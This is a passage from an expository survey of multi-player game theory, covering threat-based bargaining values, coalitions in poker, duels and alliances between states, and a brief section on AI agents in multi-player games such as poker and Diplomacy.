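With three choices, Alice and Bob can get part of the benefit of a shared signal by randomising separately. Call the choices rock, paper and scissors, though none of them beats another. With a shared signal, Alice and Bob pick two different choices at random, and Carol matches one of them two thirds of the time. Without one, their best plan is for Alice always to play rock and for Bob to toss a coin between paper and scissors. Carol avoids rock, because she would always lose 1 by playing it, and she matches Bob half the time.

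Borgs and colleagues' result already implied that separate plans are harder to compute than joint ones. One difficulty is that a search can get stuck on a separate plan that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. In the same game, Alice and Bob might settle on a separate plan that makes Carol lose 4/9 and miss the one that makes her lose 1/2. This can't happen with joint plans, because a joint plan that no small change improves is always optimal.

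### Guts poker

*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Guts Poker* (Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun, 2023) explains the rules of Guts, a form of poker that people actually play. The players pay equal stakes into a pot, receive their cards, and then decide simultaneously whether to hold or drop. If only one player holds, that player takes the pot and the round ends. If several hold, the one with the best hand takes the pot, each of the others who held pays in an amount equal to that pot, and the players get new cards. If three players hold, the two losers' payments make the new pot twice as large as the old one.

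To make the game easier to analyse, Castronova and colleagues replace each hand with a random number between 0 and 1. Each player then chooses a threshold and holds any hand above it. In the symmetric equilibrium with three players, everyone uses a threshold of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and expects to break even. A hand exactly at that threshold has an even chance of being the best of the three.

If Alice and Bob always use the same threshold as each other, Carol can guarantee that she at least breaks even. But Castronova and colleagues prove that she has no such guarantee if Alice and Bob can coordinate in other ways, even though they can't tell each other their cards. The symmetric equilibrium protects a player against one opponent who deviates from it, but not against two who deviate together.

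Buck and colleagues work out the best joint plan for one round. About seven times in eight, Alice and Bob both use a threshold of about 0.68. The rest of the time, one of them holds every hand and the other holds only hands above about 0.86. Carol's best reply is a threshold of about 0.64, slightly lower than in the equilibrium, and she expects to lose about 0.0056 of her original stake. They report that a coalition that can force a loss in one round can also force one in the full game, where the pot grows.

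Alice and Bob have to change plans on the same deal, so they need a shared signal. If they randomise separately, they can't make Carol lose on average. Whatever mixture of thresholds Alice uses, always using the average of those thresholds would be at least as good against Carol, and the same holds for Bob. Separate randomising is therefore no better than a fixed pair of thresholds, and Buck and colleagues prove that no fixed pair makes Carol lose. They conjecture that the same is true with more than three players.

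Dichter and Jiang reached the same conclusion by computer search in *Asynchronous Coalition in Multi-Player Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*. They found that Alice and Bob can't force a loss on Carol if they randomise separately, but Carol can't guarantee that she'll break even, so the game has no value. Their estimates of what she can guarantee, −0.0058 and −0.007, are rougher than the later figure.

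Whether the core is empty also depends on the shared signal. If partners share one, each pair can secure about 0.0056, and because the total is zero, no division satisfies all three pairs. If they randomise separately, a pair can secure only 0 and a single player slightly less, so the division in which everyone breaks even satisfies every coalition. The proof that the core is empty requires the worths of a coalition and of the remaining players to add up to the total, and they may fall short of it when partners randomise separately. Alice and Bob could share a signal without talking during the game by drawing up a list of random numbers beforehand and keeping it from Carol.

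## Measuring the threat power of players and coalitions

A coalition's worth is what its members can secure together, but the players must still agree on how to divide the total. One approach gives each player a share that reflects how much damage it and its possible partners could do to the others. Nash developed this method for two players, and later game theorists extended it to larger games.

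### Dividing a total between two players

In Nash's procedure, each player first declares the strategy it will use if the talks fail. Suppose these disagreement threats would give the players x₁ and x₂. Payoffs are again amounts of money that players can pay each other, so the players choose the outcome with the largest total, s, and split the gain from agreeing equally. Player 1 then gets

x₁ + ½(s − x₁ − x₂) = ½s + ½(x₁ − x₂),

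and player 2 gets ½s − ½(x₁ − x₂).

The threats affect these shares only through the difference x₁ − x₂. Player 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible if the talks fail, and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game, which has a value, d. Player 1 ends up with ½(s + d) and player 2 with ½(s − d). Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this shortcut to Lloyd Shapley and illustrate it with the following game, where player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column.

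| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Row 2** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 has the stronger threat. In row 1 it is always 1 point ahead of player 2, and in row 2 it is always 1 point behind. Player 1 therefore decides who is ahead, so d is 1, and the largest total of 3 is split into 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Each player can guarantee itself exactly 0, and every pair of payoffs in the table also appears reversed, so these facts alone would suggest an equal split of 1.5 each.

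Player 2 can't change this by threatening to play column 2. If player 1 sticks to row 1, the players get −1 and −2 without an agreement. An agreement would gain them 6 in total, or 3 each, so they would again end up with 2 and 1.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found the same formula independently. They split each pair of payoffs (a, b) into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player gets the average, (a + b)/2. In the competitive part, player 1 gets (a − b)/2 and player 2 gets the negative of that. The players share the best result of the cooperative part, 1.5 each in the example, and then adjust it by the value of the competitive part, 0.5. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, a shorter paper from 2011, notes that a computer can work out both parts quickly.

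### What a threat costs the player who makes it

In the original Row-Column example, the largest total is 3. Row can stay level with Column by playing ii, which leaves both with 0, and Column can keep Row from getting ahead by playing I. So d is 0, and each gets 3/2. Row would get 2 with Schelling's kind of threat, where it gives Column an ultimatum, but in Nash's procedure both players prepare for the talks to fail and share the gain from reaching an agreement.

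What a player loses by carrying out a threat also matters more for disagreement threats than for ultimatums. Suppose again that playing ii lost Row a hundred points instead of one, leaving it with −99. The ultimatum would work as well as before, but as a disagreement threat, ii would put Row 99 points behind. Row would do better to threaten i, which leaves it at most 1 behind, so d is −1 and Row gets only 1. Luce and Raiffa's phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" fits disagreement threats, even if Schelling was right that it doesn't fit costly threats.

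Security levels don't account for what a player loses by carrying out a threat. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, player 1 chooses between payoffs of (3, 3) and (0, 1), and player 2 has no choice. The players' security levels are 3 and 1. If each received its security level and half of the remaining 2 points, they would get 4 and 2. But to reduce player 2's payoff from 3 to 1, player 1 must reduce its own from 3 to 0. Neither choice gives player 1 more than player 2, and the first gives them equal payoffs, so d is 0 and each player gets 3.

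The same problem arises with two firms that can each ruin the other by flooding the market. Both have a security level of 0, which suggests splitting a cartel's profits equally even if one firm has lower costs. In *Cooperative strategic games*, the published version of their paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) show that the difference game gives the high-cost firm only half of what it could earn as a monopolist. The low-cost firm gets the rest of the cartel's profits because flooding the market would cost it less.

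### Threat power with more than two players

John Harsanyi extended Nash's method to more than two players in 1963. In Myerson's alternative approach, *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), every set of players chooses a joint threat, and a rule then turns all the threats into a settlement. Kohlberg and Neyman later found a simpler formula for Harsanyi's solution.

They start by letting each coalition S play against everyone else. Its threat power, d(S), is the largest lead in total payoff that it can guarantee:

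d(S) = max over P of [ min over Q of (expected total for S − expected total for the others) ],

where P and Q are the joint strategies of S and of the other players. By the minimax theorem, the others have a threat power of −d(S). For all the players together, the threat power is the largest total available, s.

For each coalition size, from one player to everyone, we average the threat power of the coalitions that include a given player. That player's share is the average of these numbers over all the sizes. With two players, player 1 gets ½d + ½s, as before. Harsanyi called the result the modified Shapley value, and others call it the Harsanyi–Shapley value.

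The same number also results if the players arrive one at a time in a random order. Each player receives the threat power of the group present just after it arrives, and its value is the average of what it receives over all orders.

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the largest total available.
- *Symmetry.* Two players get equal shares if they always receive the same payoffs and exchanging their strategies changes nothing.
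- *Null player.* A player gets nothing if its payoff is always zero and its actions affect nobody.
- *Additivity.* If the players play two unrelated games at once, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.
- *Balanced threats.* If no coalition smaller than the whole group can guarantee itself a lead over the others, everyone gets the same share.

Shapley had already used versions of the first four axioms to divide the worths of coalitions. The axiom of balanced threats extends a feature of Nash's solution, in which two players split the total equally if neither can guarantee a lead. In the 2021 version, Kohlberg and Neyman weaken the axiom so that it applies only when the largest total is also zero, and everyone then gets zero. They motivate it with a public official who might exploit the power to shift rewards between groups, but would have nothing to sell without that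 power.

The proof uses the fact that for any game G, there is a game U in which every coalition has the opposite threat power. If the players play both at once, all threat powers are zero, so everyone gets zero by the axiom of balanced threats. By additivity, each player's share in G is then the negative of their share in U. The same argument, with the same U, applies to every other game with the same threat powers as G, so all of those games must have the same shares.

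The remaining step is to find the shares for some simple games from which any set of threat powers can be built. In one kind of game, each member of a group gets 1 if all the members consent, and nobody gets anything otherwise. Symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom give each member a share of 1 and everyone else a share of 0.

### The price of a veto

Suppose that four players each get 1 if player 1 approves a project and 0 if player 1 refuses. A coalition of k players that includes player 1 gets k − (4 − k) more than the other players combined if player 1 approves, and 0 more if player 1 refuses. Its threat power is the larger of these two differences, which is 0 for one or two members, 2 for three members and 4 for all four. Player 1's share is the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5, and the other players get 5/6 each.

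As the number of players grows, the veto player's share approaches a quarter of total output. In Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, requiring the approval of two such players raises their combined share to about 42 per cent. If either player's approval is enough, their combined share is only one twelfth, because one player's refusal does no damage unless the other also refuses.

The veto is worth less if using it lowers the spoiler's own payoff. If refusing lowers player 1's payoff by c in the four-player game, player 1's share falls to 1.5 − c/4. If c is 2 or more, everyone gets 1 and the veto is worth nothing. In large groups, if the spoiler loses an amount equal to a fraction f of the output that the refusal destroys, the spoiler's share of the output is (1 − f)²/4. A penalty equal to half the destroyed output would reduce that share from a quarter to a sixteenth.

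### When the total is constant

If all payoffs add up to c and coalition S gets x, the others get c − x, so S leads by 2x − c. The most that S can guarantee itself is its worth, v(S). Therefore

d(S) = 2v(S) − c.

A coalition no longer has to choose between helping itself and harming the others, because the same strategy does both. With two players, let v be the value of the game. Player 1's share is then

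½c + ½(2v − c) = v,

and player 2 gets c − v. Each player gets exactly what it could guarantee itself without bargaining, so disagreement threats add nothing. Harsanyi mentions a related fact in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994): the best threats in Nash's bargaining theory have maximin and minimax properties.

Kohlberg and Neyman say that a coalition has an "effective threat" if its threat power is positive, which means that it is guaranteed a lead, whatever the cause. The term can be confusing, because players in two-player constant-sum games can have effective threats too. In the earlier numerical example, where the value was 1.5 and the total was 0, Row's threat power is 3, but Row still can't gain anything by threatening to do something that would hurt Row. Even in a game with no choices, where player 1 always gets 2 and player 2 always gets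 1, player 1 has an effective threat.

In a three-player game, a player can be weaker when the total is constant than when that player can destroy some of it. Suppose the last five litres held by Butte's filling-station attendant are worth 1 to whichever driver gets them. If the attendant has to sell to one of the two drivers, any two of the three can secure the whole amount, so this is the majority game and each gets ⅓. If he can refuse to sell to either, the drivers can't secure anything without him, so his share rises to ⅔ and each driver's falls to 1/6.

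### Row, Column and the bystander

The Row-Column game with a bystander has a constant total of 3, so each coalition's threat power is twice its worth minus 3.

| Coalition | Worth | Threat power |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | −1 |
| Column | 0 | −3 |
| Bystander | 0 | −3 |
| Column and the bystander | 2 | 1 |
| Row and the bystander | 3 | 3 |
| Row and Column | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

For Row, the averages over coalitions of one, two and three players are −1, 3 and 3, so its share is 5/3. For Column, they are −3, 2 and 3, so its share is 2/3. The bystander also gets 2/3. Without the bystander, Row and Column would get 3/2 each.

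Adding the bystander lowers Column's share by 5/6 of a point, which is more than half of it. In the two-player game, Row could answer I with ii, but both players would then get nothing, so Row wouldn't be ahead. With three players, the same response gives the 3 points to the bystander, who can compensate Row. Together, they can finish 3 points ahead of Column, whereas Row alone could only tie.

Row's own share rises by only 1/6, because the bystander can also side with Column. If Column picks I, Row can't get more than 1 point, which leaves 2 for Column and the bystander to share.

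The players can reach these shares by playing i and I, which gives 1 point to Row and 2 to Column, and then having Column transfer 2/3 of a point each to Row and the bystander. The bystander receives its share for staying out of a partnership with Row. Row would still do better with a believable ultimatum of the kind Schelling described, which would give Row 2 points and the bystander nothing.

In other games, the bystander has to pay. Kohlberg and Neyman describe a game in which players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions. All three players get 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Player 3 makes no choice, but it pays each of the others 2/9 because they can threaten to lower its payoff by not cooperating. If nobody's choices could affect a bystander's payoff, its presence wouldn't affect the others.

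### Binding agreements and money

The formula requires more cooperation than the minimax theorem does. As Harsanyi explains in the discussion by Kuhn and colleagues, Nash's cooperative games let players make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. In the example with a bystander, Row and Column's shares total 7/3, but the two could secure 3 without the bystander. Because the core is empty, every other division also gives some coalition a reason to break away, so the agreement has to bind all three players.

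The players must also be able to pay each other in units that are worth the same to everyone. Such payments can create a reason to bargain in a game that would otherwise be constant-sum. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Alice wins £100 if the calls match while Bob wins £1 if they differ. Without payments, each player maximizes their chance of winning, and on average Alice gets £50 and Bob gets 50p. If they can make a contract, Bob can agree to let Alice win. The largest total is then £100 and the value of the difference game is £49.50, so Alice keeps £74.75 and pays Bob £25.25.

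Kalai and Kalai present their formula mainly as advice to an arbitrator and don't claim it describes how people actually bargain. An arbitrator could use other rules. Ray and Vohra (2024) would subtract disagreement payoffs before dividing the gains, but they instead use coalitional threats to limit which agreements are acceptable.

Players can also gain by withholding information. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, firm 1 earns 4 if it and firm 2 choose the same one of two technologies and the market favours that technology. Firm 2 earns nothing directly. If neither knows which technology the market will favour, the largest expected total is 2, and the formula gives 1.5 to firm 1 and 0.5 to firm 2. If a third firm knows, the total rises to 4, and the formula gives 2 to firm 1 and 1 to each of the others. A fourth firm with the same knowledge would reduce the informed firms' shares to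 1/3 each and raise firm 2's to 4/3.

### Games that last, and threats that produce nothing

In many games, what the players do now changes the situation they will face next. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to such games in two ways. The first is to calculate the lead that each coalition could guarantee over the whole future, then average these leads as before. The second is to apply the formula to one situation at a time, counting each player's expected future share as part of its present payoff.

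The two methods agree for two players, because the players' shares depend only on their total and their difference, and each of these can be calculated separately over the whole future. With three players, different sets of threat powers can lead to the same shares, so the future strength of each coalition can't be worked out from the players' future shares. The two methods can then give different answers, and the situation-by-situation method no longer satisfies the axiom of balanced threats.

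It does, however, provide a schedule of payments. In each situation, the players take the joint action with the highest expected total, counting future payoffs. Each player then pays or receives the difference between its share and what that action would give it. The expected payments add up to zero.

A single number for threat power combines what a coalition can earn with the harm it can do. In *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, Bludov and Musin (2025) instead describe separately what each coalition can produce for its members and what threats it can make against everyone else. In one of their examples, no coalition of the three players can produce anything. Without threats, each player could accept 0. But player 3 can block any division that gives the other two less than 1 between them, and the players have nothing from which to provide that amount.

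In ordinary games with an empty core, players can still find stable payoffs if they may split their time between coalitions. In the majority game, for instance, each player could spend half its time with each of the others. Each pair can give its members ½ each, and no coalition can offer them more, although the three payoffs total more than the prize. Bludov and Musin show that threats can rule out even this weaker kind of stability. In their example, players 1 and 2 can receive payoffs only from coalitions that produce nothing, so no division of their time can give them the 1 point they need.

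## When the weak combine against the strong, and when they do not

A player's threat power depends on which coalitions can win, which in many conflicts depends on how strong each player is. Suppose Carol has a strength of 4, Bob has 3 and Alice has 2, and any group with more than half of the total strength can take a prize of 1. Half of the total is 4.5, so any two players can win together and nobody can win alone, as in the majority game. Carol therefore can't demand more from a partner than Alice can, although she is twice as strong.

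If the strengths are 5, 2 and 2, Carol wins alone. The two weaker players can defeat the strongest only if the strongest holds less than half of the total strength. The table shows what each player can demand from a partnership, assuming that two evenly matched sides split the prize.

| Strengths (Carol, Bob, Alice) | Carol can demand | Bob and Alice can each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | ½ | ½ |
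| 4, 2, 2 | ¾ | ¼ |
| 5, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |

With four or more players, a strong player can have an advantage even with less than half of the total strength. If the strengths are 2, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest player needs only one partner to win, while the others can win without it only if all three combine. The formula for threat power gives the strongest player half the prize and each of the others one sixth.

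### The smallest winning coalition

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that if players are rational, fully informed and able to pay each other, only minimal winning coalitions form. These are coalitions that would no longer win if any member left. The prize is fixed, so if a coalition would still win without one of its members, the others can expel that member and keep its share.

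Suppose five parties have 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 seats out of 100. Three coalitions have a majority that they would lose if any member left: 40 with 26, 40 with 25, and 26 with 25. If partners divide power in proportion to their seats, the party with 26 gets 39 per cent by joining the largest party and 51 per cent by joining the party with 25. The party with 25 also gets more by joining the party with 26 than by joining the largest party, so the two combine and keep the largest party out. By the same rule, Bob and Alice would combine against Carol.

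This second step needs the rule about proportional shares. Without it, the largest party could offer the party with 26 seats more than its proportional share, and Riker's principle alone doesn't determine which of the three coalitions will form. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected that minimal coalitions are also unstable, which fits the finding that constant-sum games like this one have an empty core. Players may also want a few spare members if they aren't sure everyone will vote as promised. Riker allowed for this in real politics, where he expected coalitions to be as large as their members believe they need to be.

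### A three-way duel

The strongest player can become the common target even if nobody agrees to it. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, describe a shooting match in which Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Carol every time. They fire in that order until one person is left, and may fire into the air. The survivor gets 1 and the others get 0, so the game is constant-sum.

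Bob will aim at Carol, because if he killed Alice instead, Carol would kill him with the next shot. Carol will aim at Bob, because she would rather face Alice, a weak shot, than Bob, a good one. Neither has a reason to shoot at Alice while the other is alive.

Suppose Alice fires into the air. Bob then hits Carol with probability ⅔, which leaves Alice with the first shot in a duel against Bob. Let D be her chance of winning that duel. She wins at once with probability ⅓. With probability ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9, they both miss and are back where they started. So

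D = ⅓ + (2/9)D, which gives D = 3/7.

If Bob misses Carol, she kills him, and Alice has one shot at her before Carol fires back. The three survival chances are therefore:

- Alice: ⅔ × 3/7 + ⅓ × ⅓ = 25/63
- Bob: ⅔ × 4/7 = 24/63
- Carol: ⅓ × ⅔ = 14/63

The worst shot is the most likely to survive, and the perfect shot is the least likely.

Alice does worse if she tries to hit someone than if she fires into the air, which gives her a chance of about 40 per cent. If she shoots at Carol and hits, Bob gets the first shot in their duel, and her chance falls to 1/7. Her overall chance from aiming at Carol is 59/189, or about 31 per cent. Aiming at Bob is worse still, at 50/189, because if she hits him, Carol kills her.

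These results depend heavily on the rules. If Carol fires before Bob, she kills him, and Alice then has one shot at her. Carol's chance of surviving rises from 2/9 to 2/3, Alice's falls to 1/3, and Bob has no chance. In *When the Weak Survives Taking Advantage of Rivalry Between Stronger Opponents?*, Kersmo finds the same pattern in a two-round match with hit rates of 30, 80 and 100 per cent. The player who never misses survives 70 per cent of the time if they fire before the middle player, and 14 per cent of the time otherwise. The weakest player's place in the order doesn't affect their chances.

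If the rules forbid firing into the air, Alice has to shoot at Carol, and Bob becomes the most likely survivor, with a chance of 34/63. Flitney and Abbott point out that Alice may also do better by helping Bob to kill Carol if the number of rounds is fixed. Amengual and Toral report in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that even when the next shooter is chosen at random, the best shot need not have the best chance of surviving.

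If all three are perfect shots and there is no last round, nobody wants to kill first, because the third player would then kill the killer. Flitney and Abbott conclude that everyone survives. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour reach a different result in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (2000) for matches with a known number of rounds. They assume that each player wants above all to survive, and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. Somebody always shoots in equilibrium, and if the players fire simultaneously for two or more rounds, all three die. An enforceable agreement to hold fire would save them, and no coalition could be sure of doing better by leaving it. The players can share this interest because a match that can kill all three is not constant-sum.

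### Threats and counter-threats between states

A target can sometimes protect itself by giving resources to one of its attackers. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, study states that compete for a fixed stock of resources. A state's resources are also its strength, so a coalition with more than half of the total can take whatever it likes from the others. A threat is a plan by such a coalition to redivide the resources so that all of its members gain. The threatened states can reply with a counter-threat that offers some of those members a deal they like at least as well. Carrying out a threat benefits the states that make it, so Schelling would call it a warning.

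Niou and Ordeshook call a system stable if every state survives, and its resources stable if their division doesn't change.

Suppose Carol, Bob and Alice are states with resources of 4, 3 and 2. A state with more than half of the total could take everything, so no state will help another get more than 4.5. This is therefore the most any of them can expect from an alliance.

If Carol and Bob threaten Alice, she can give Carol 0.5. Carol then has 4.5 and can gain nothing more from an attack that Bob would be willing to join. Bob and Alice have 4.5 between them, which isn't enough to defeat Carol. If Bob and Alice threaten Carol instead, she can give Bob 1.5, which brings him to 4.5 without a war. In each case all three states survive, but the threatened state has to give up part of what it has.

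The original division could not have lasted, because as long as every state has less than half of the resources, any two can gain by taking some from the third. Polborn and Polborn (2025) note in *Power Consolidation* that stability in Niou and Ordeshook's model requires one state to hold exactly half of the resources.

A very small state may have nothing to bargain with. Suppose the five parties from the earlier example are states with resources of 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4. No winning coalition needs either of the two smallest. Even if the state with 5 gave everything it has to the largest, the largest would have only 45, less than half the total. Niou and Ordeshook call such states inessential, and larger states can divide them up without weakening their own positions.

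### Why the weaker ally may refuse

A coalition that can defeat the strongest player may not form. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a group of rulers who share the benefits of power in proportion to their strength. Any coalition with more than half of the total strength can eliminate the other rulers. The survivors keep their strength and can't make binding promises to spare each other.

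Suppose Bob and Alice eliminate Carol. Bob then holds 3 of the remaining 5 units of strength and can eliminate Alice. Alice foresees this and refuses to join him. Neither of them will join Carol, because she would then eliminate whichever one had helped her. In every pair, the weaker member would be eliminated next, so nobody attacks and Carol keeps 4/9 of the benefits.

The result changes if the two weaker rulers are exactly equal. If Carol has a strength of 4 and Bob and Alice have 3 each, Bob and Alice can eliminate Carol, and neither can then overpower the other. Each expects half of the benefits instead of three tenths, so they attack.

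Larger groups can be stable too. Polborn and Polborn give the example of four rulers with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker rulers have a combined strength of 21 and could eliminate the strongest, but the ruler with 11 could then eliminate the other two. If anyone helped the strongest remove one of the others, the strongest would have more than half of the remaining strength. The weaker partners therefore have reason to refuse every attack.

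### When the stronger side can lose

This peace relies on the stronger side winning every fight. Polborn and Polborn change that assumption, so that a side with strength a beats a side with strength d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α).

An advantage in strength matters more when α is larger. When α is 2, for example, Bob beats Alice 9 times in 13. One player can also attack another without an ally, and the third player can then join either side or stay out.

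When α is greater than 1, two survivors never remain at peace, because the stronger one's chance of winning is larger than its share of the benefits. But two weak players may combine even though both know that one will later destroy the other. Suppose all three players are equally strong and α is 2. Two allies beat the third with probability 4/5, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each ally therefore has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything, which is better than a third of the benefits.

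Near-equality between the two weaker players matters because, if they ally, the weaker of them has to survive a second fight, against the other. The middle player always gains by attacking the strongest with the weakest player's help, so the weakest decides whether this coalition forms. Alliances led by the strongest are a smaller danger to the group, because anyone willing to join the strongest player would do at least as well by joining the other weaker player.

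The table applies the model to strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Each number is a player's share of the benefits in peace, or its chance of taking everything in a war.

| | Carol (4) | Bob (3) | Alice (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| α = 2, Alice joins Bob against Carol | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| α = 2, Alice stays out | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| α = 3, Alice joins Bob against Carol | 0.339 | 0.510 | 0.151 |
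| α = 3, Alice stays out | 0.625 | 0.229 | 0.146 |

If α is 2, Alice would stay out of a fight between Carol and Bob, so Carol can attack Bob and raise her chance of taking everything to 0.51. If α is 3, Alice would rather have peace than any of these fights. But once Bob attacks Carol, Alice does slightly better by helping him than by waiting to face the winner, who would probably be Carol. Bob therefore attacks, because doing so raises his prospects from 0.33 to 0.51.

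Bob might not have to strike first. He can tell Alice that he will attack Carol whether or not she agrees to an alliance. This is a warning rather than a threat, so she may as well agree. Polborn and Polborn prove that if the strongest player has less than half of the strength and all three strengths differ, the middle player can force the weakest to join in this way whenever α is large enough. As α grows, their model approaches that of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in which the same three players stay at peace. The outcomes differ because Polborn and Polborn allow a player to attack without an ally.

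Polborn and Polborn find that only a few divisions of strength lead to peace, all at intermediate values of α, and some of these may not. In one example they count as peaceful, the players have strengths of 5, 4 and 1, and α is 2.2. If the strongest player attacks the middle one, the weakest does best to stay out. The strongest then takes everything with probability 0.60, so it expects more from attacking than the half it gets in peace.

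Destructive fighting can make the weakest player the victim instead. Suppose, in the same example, that an even battle destroys half of the prize and a one-sided battle destroys very little. The two stronger players would no longer want to fight each other. The strongest can then attack the weakest while destroying little of the prize, and the middle player can safely stand aside because it won't be next. Polborn and Polborn compare a similar case with the end of the Second Roman Triumvirate. Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest of the three, while Mark Antony did nothing, although Octavian later defeated Antony as well.

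### Rivals in the same alliance

Fear of an ally can also make an alliance fight harder. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, by Niou and Zeigler, models countries that each divide their resources between production and fighting. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on fighting. The prize is the resources not spent on fighting, so the game isn't constant-sum.

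Two countries form an alliance against a third. The alliance collapses with some fixed probability, and all three then fight separately. If it holds and the allies win, they divide the loser's remaining resources according to how much each contributed. The table follows from Niou and Zeigler's formulas for three countries that each hold a third of the resources.

| Chance of collapse | Allies' total effort | Outsider's effort | Chance that the outsider loses | Payoff to each ally | Payoff to the outsider |
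|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 4/9 | 0.123 | 0.309 |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.309 | 0.247 | 5/9 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

If the alliance is completely reliable, each ally leaves much of the fighting to the other. Together they have two thirds of the resources, yet they spend less than the outsider and lose more often than they win. The risk of collapse makes each ally arm against the other, and they can also use those arms against the outsider. Niou and Zeigler call this the "Alliance Paradox" and prove that rivalry between the allies always raises the alliance's chance of winning.

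They also prove that some degree of rivalry raises an ally's payoff, but in this example the gain is at most about 1 per cent. The outsider loses far more than the allies gain, and most of the difference goes into fighting.

Rivalry can also shift the burden of fighting onto the weaker ally. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the allies hold 46 and 29 per cent of all resources. If the alliance is certain to hold, the stronger ally spends about 37 per cent of its resources on fighting and the weaker about 1 per cent. If the alliance has an even chance of collapsing, those shares are about 35 and 45 per cent.

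A weak country may therefore prefer an unreliable partner of its own size to a more reliable but stronger one. If the three countries have resources of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a weak country does better allying with the other weak country than with the strong one, even if the first alliance has a 50 per cent chance of collapse and the second only 25 per cent.

Niou and Zeigler cite Zeigler's earlier study of civil wars, in which about 75 per cent of rebel alliances joined groups that had fought each other or had opposing ideologies. Such alliances were also a significant predictor of a return to war. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that rivalry made the rebels fight harder.

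In Polborn and Polborn's model, players always fight with all their strength, so distrust can't increase their effort. In Niou and Zeigler's, allies can choose how much to spend but not whether to betray each other, because the model takes the chance of collapse as given. Neither model shows what happens when fear of betrayal both discourages players from joining an alliance and makes those who do join fight harder.

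### What makes an ally safe

Alice would have no reason to refuse an alliance if Bob could bind himself to share the prize with her. If nobody can enforce a contract between them, Bob may be able to make himself harmless instead. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which players can destroy some of their strength to become trustworthy allies. Suppose Carol, Bob and Alice have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the stronger side always wins. If Bob reduces his strength to 3, he and Alice can still defeat Carol, and neither can then eliminate the other. Bob gives up a quarter of his strength, but his share of the benefits rises from a third to a half. This doesn't work with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, because Bob would have to reduce his strength to 2, and he and Alice could then only tie with Carol.

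Alice's refusal also depends on foresight. If she considered only the next fight, she would help Bob eliminate Carol, and Bob would then eliminate her. Something similar happened among the Soviet leaders after Lenin's death. Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin against Trotsky. Stalin then expelled them with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, before turning on those three too. Polborn and Polborn think that some of these men must have regretted their earlier choices. But regret doesn't prove that they were short-sighted, since a player may join an alliance that is a good gamble and still lose.

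Whether winnings add to strength can matter as much as either of these. If Bob and Alice can take Carol's 4 units of strength and divide them as they like, Bob can take 1.5 and Alice 2.5. Each then has 4.5, so neither can overpower the other and Alice can safely join. If they divide the 4 units in proportion to their original strengths, Bob ends up with 5.4 and Alice with 3.6, and she is in as much danger as before.

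Victory can also weaken the winner. Suppose Alice has strength 2, Bob 3, and Carol 4, and the stronger of two fighters always wins but loses as much strength as the defeated player had. If Carol defeats Bob, she has 1 left and Alice can beat her. If Carol defeats Alice, she has 2 left and Bob can beat her. If Bob defeats Alice, he has 1 left and Carol can beat him. Whoever stays out of the first fight wins, so each player wants the other two to fight first.

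## What artificial agents do in games with three or more players

For decades, AI researchers measured their progress on backgammon, draughts, chess, Go and two-player poker, all two-player zero-sum games. Hughes and colleagues explain that these games were attractive because human experts provide a clear standard of performance, the size of the game tree gives a rough idea of how hard a game is, and a program that plays its minimax strategy doesn't need to adapt to its opponent.

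This last property makes self-play especially useful. In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. With a suitable learning method, its strategy approaches the minimax strategy, which guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. If the game treats both players alike, the program will at least break even on average, even against people it did not play in training.

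With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer gives this protection, so to get more than its security level, a program needs a strategy that suits the other players. Researchers can test the program against a chosen set of opponents, but good results may not carry over to others.

Some programs have done very well without a guarantee. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that Pluribus, which learned mainly by self-play, had beaten professionals at six-player poker. Poker's rules forbid collusion, which removes much of the danger from coalitions. Diplomacy, a board game about seven European powers, has no such rule. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes it as a zero-sum game in which players must still form coalitions, through private, non-binding talks.

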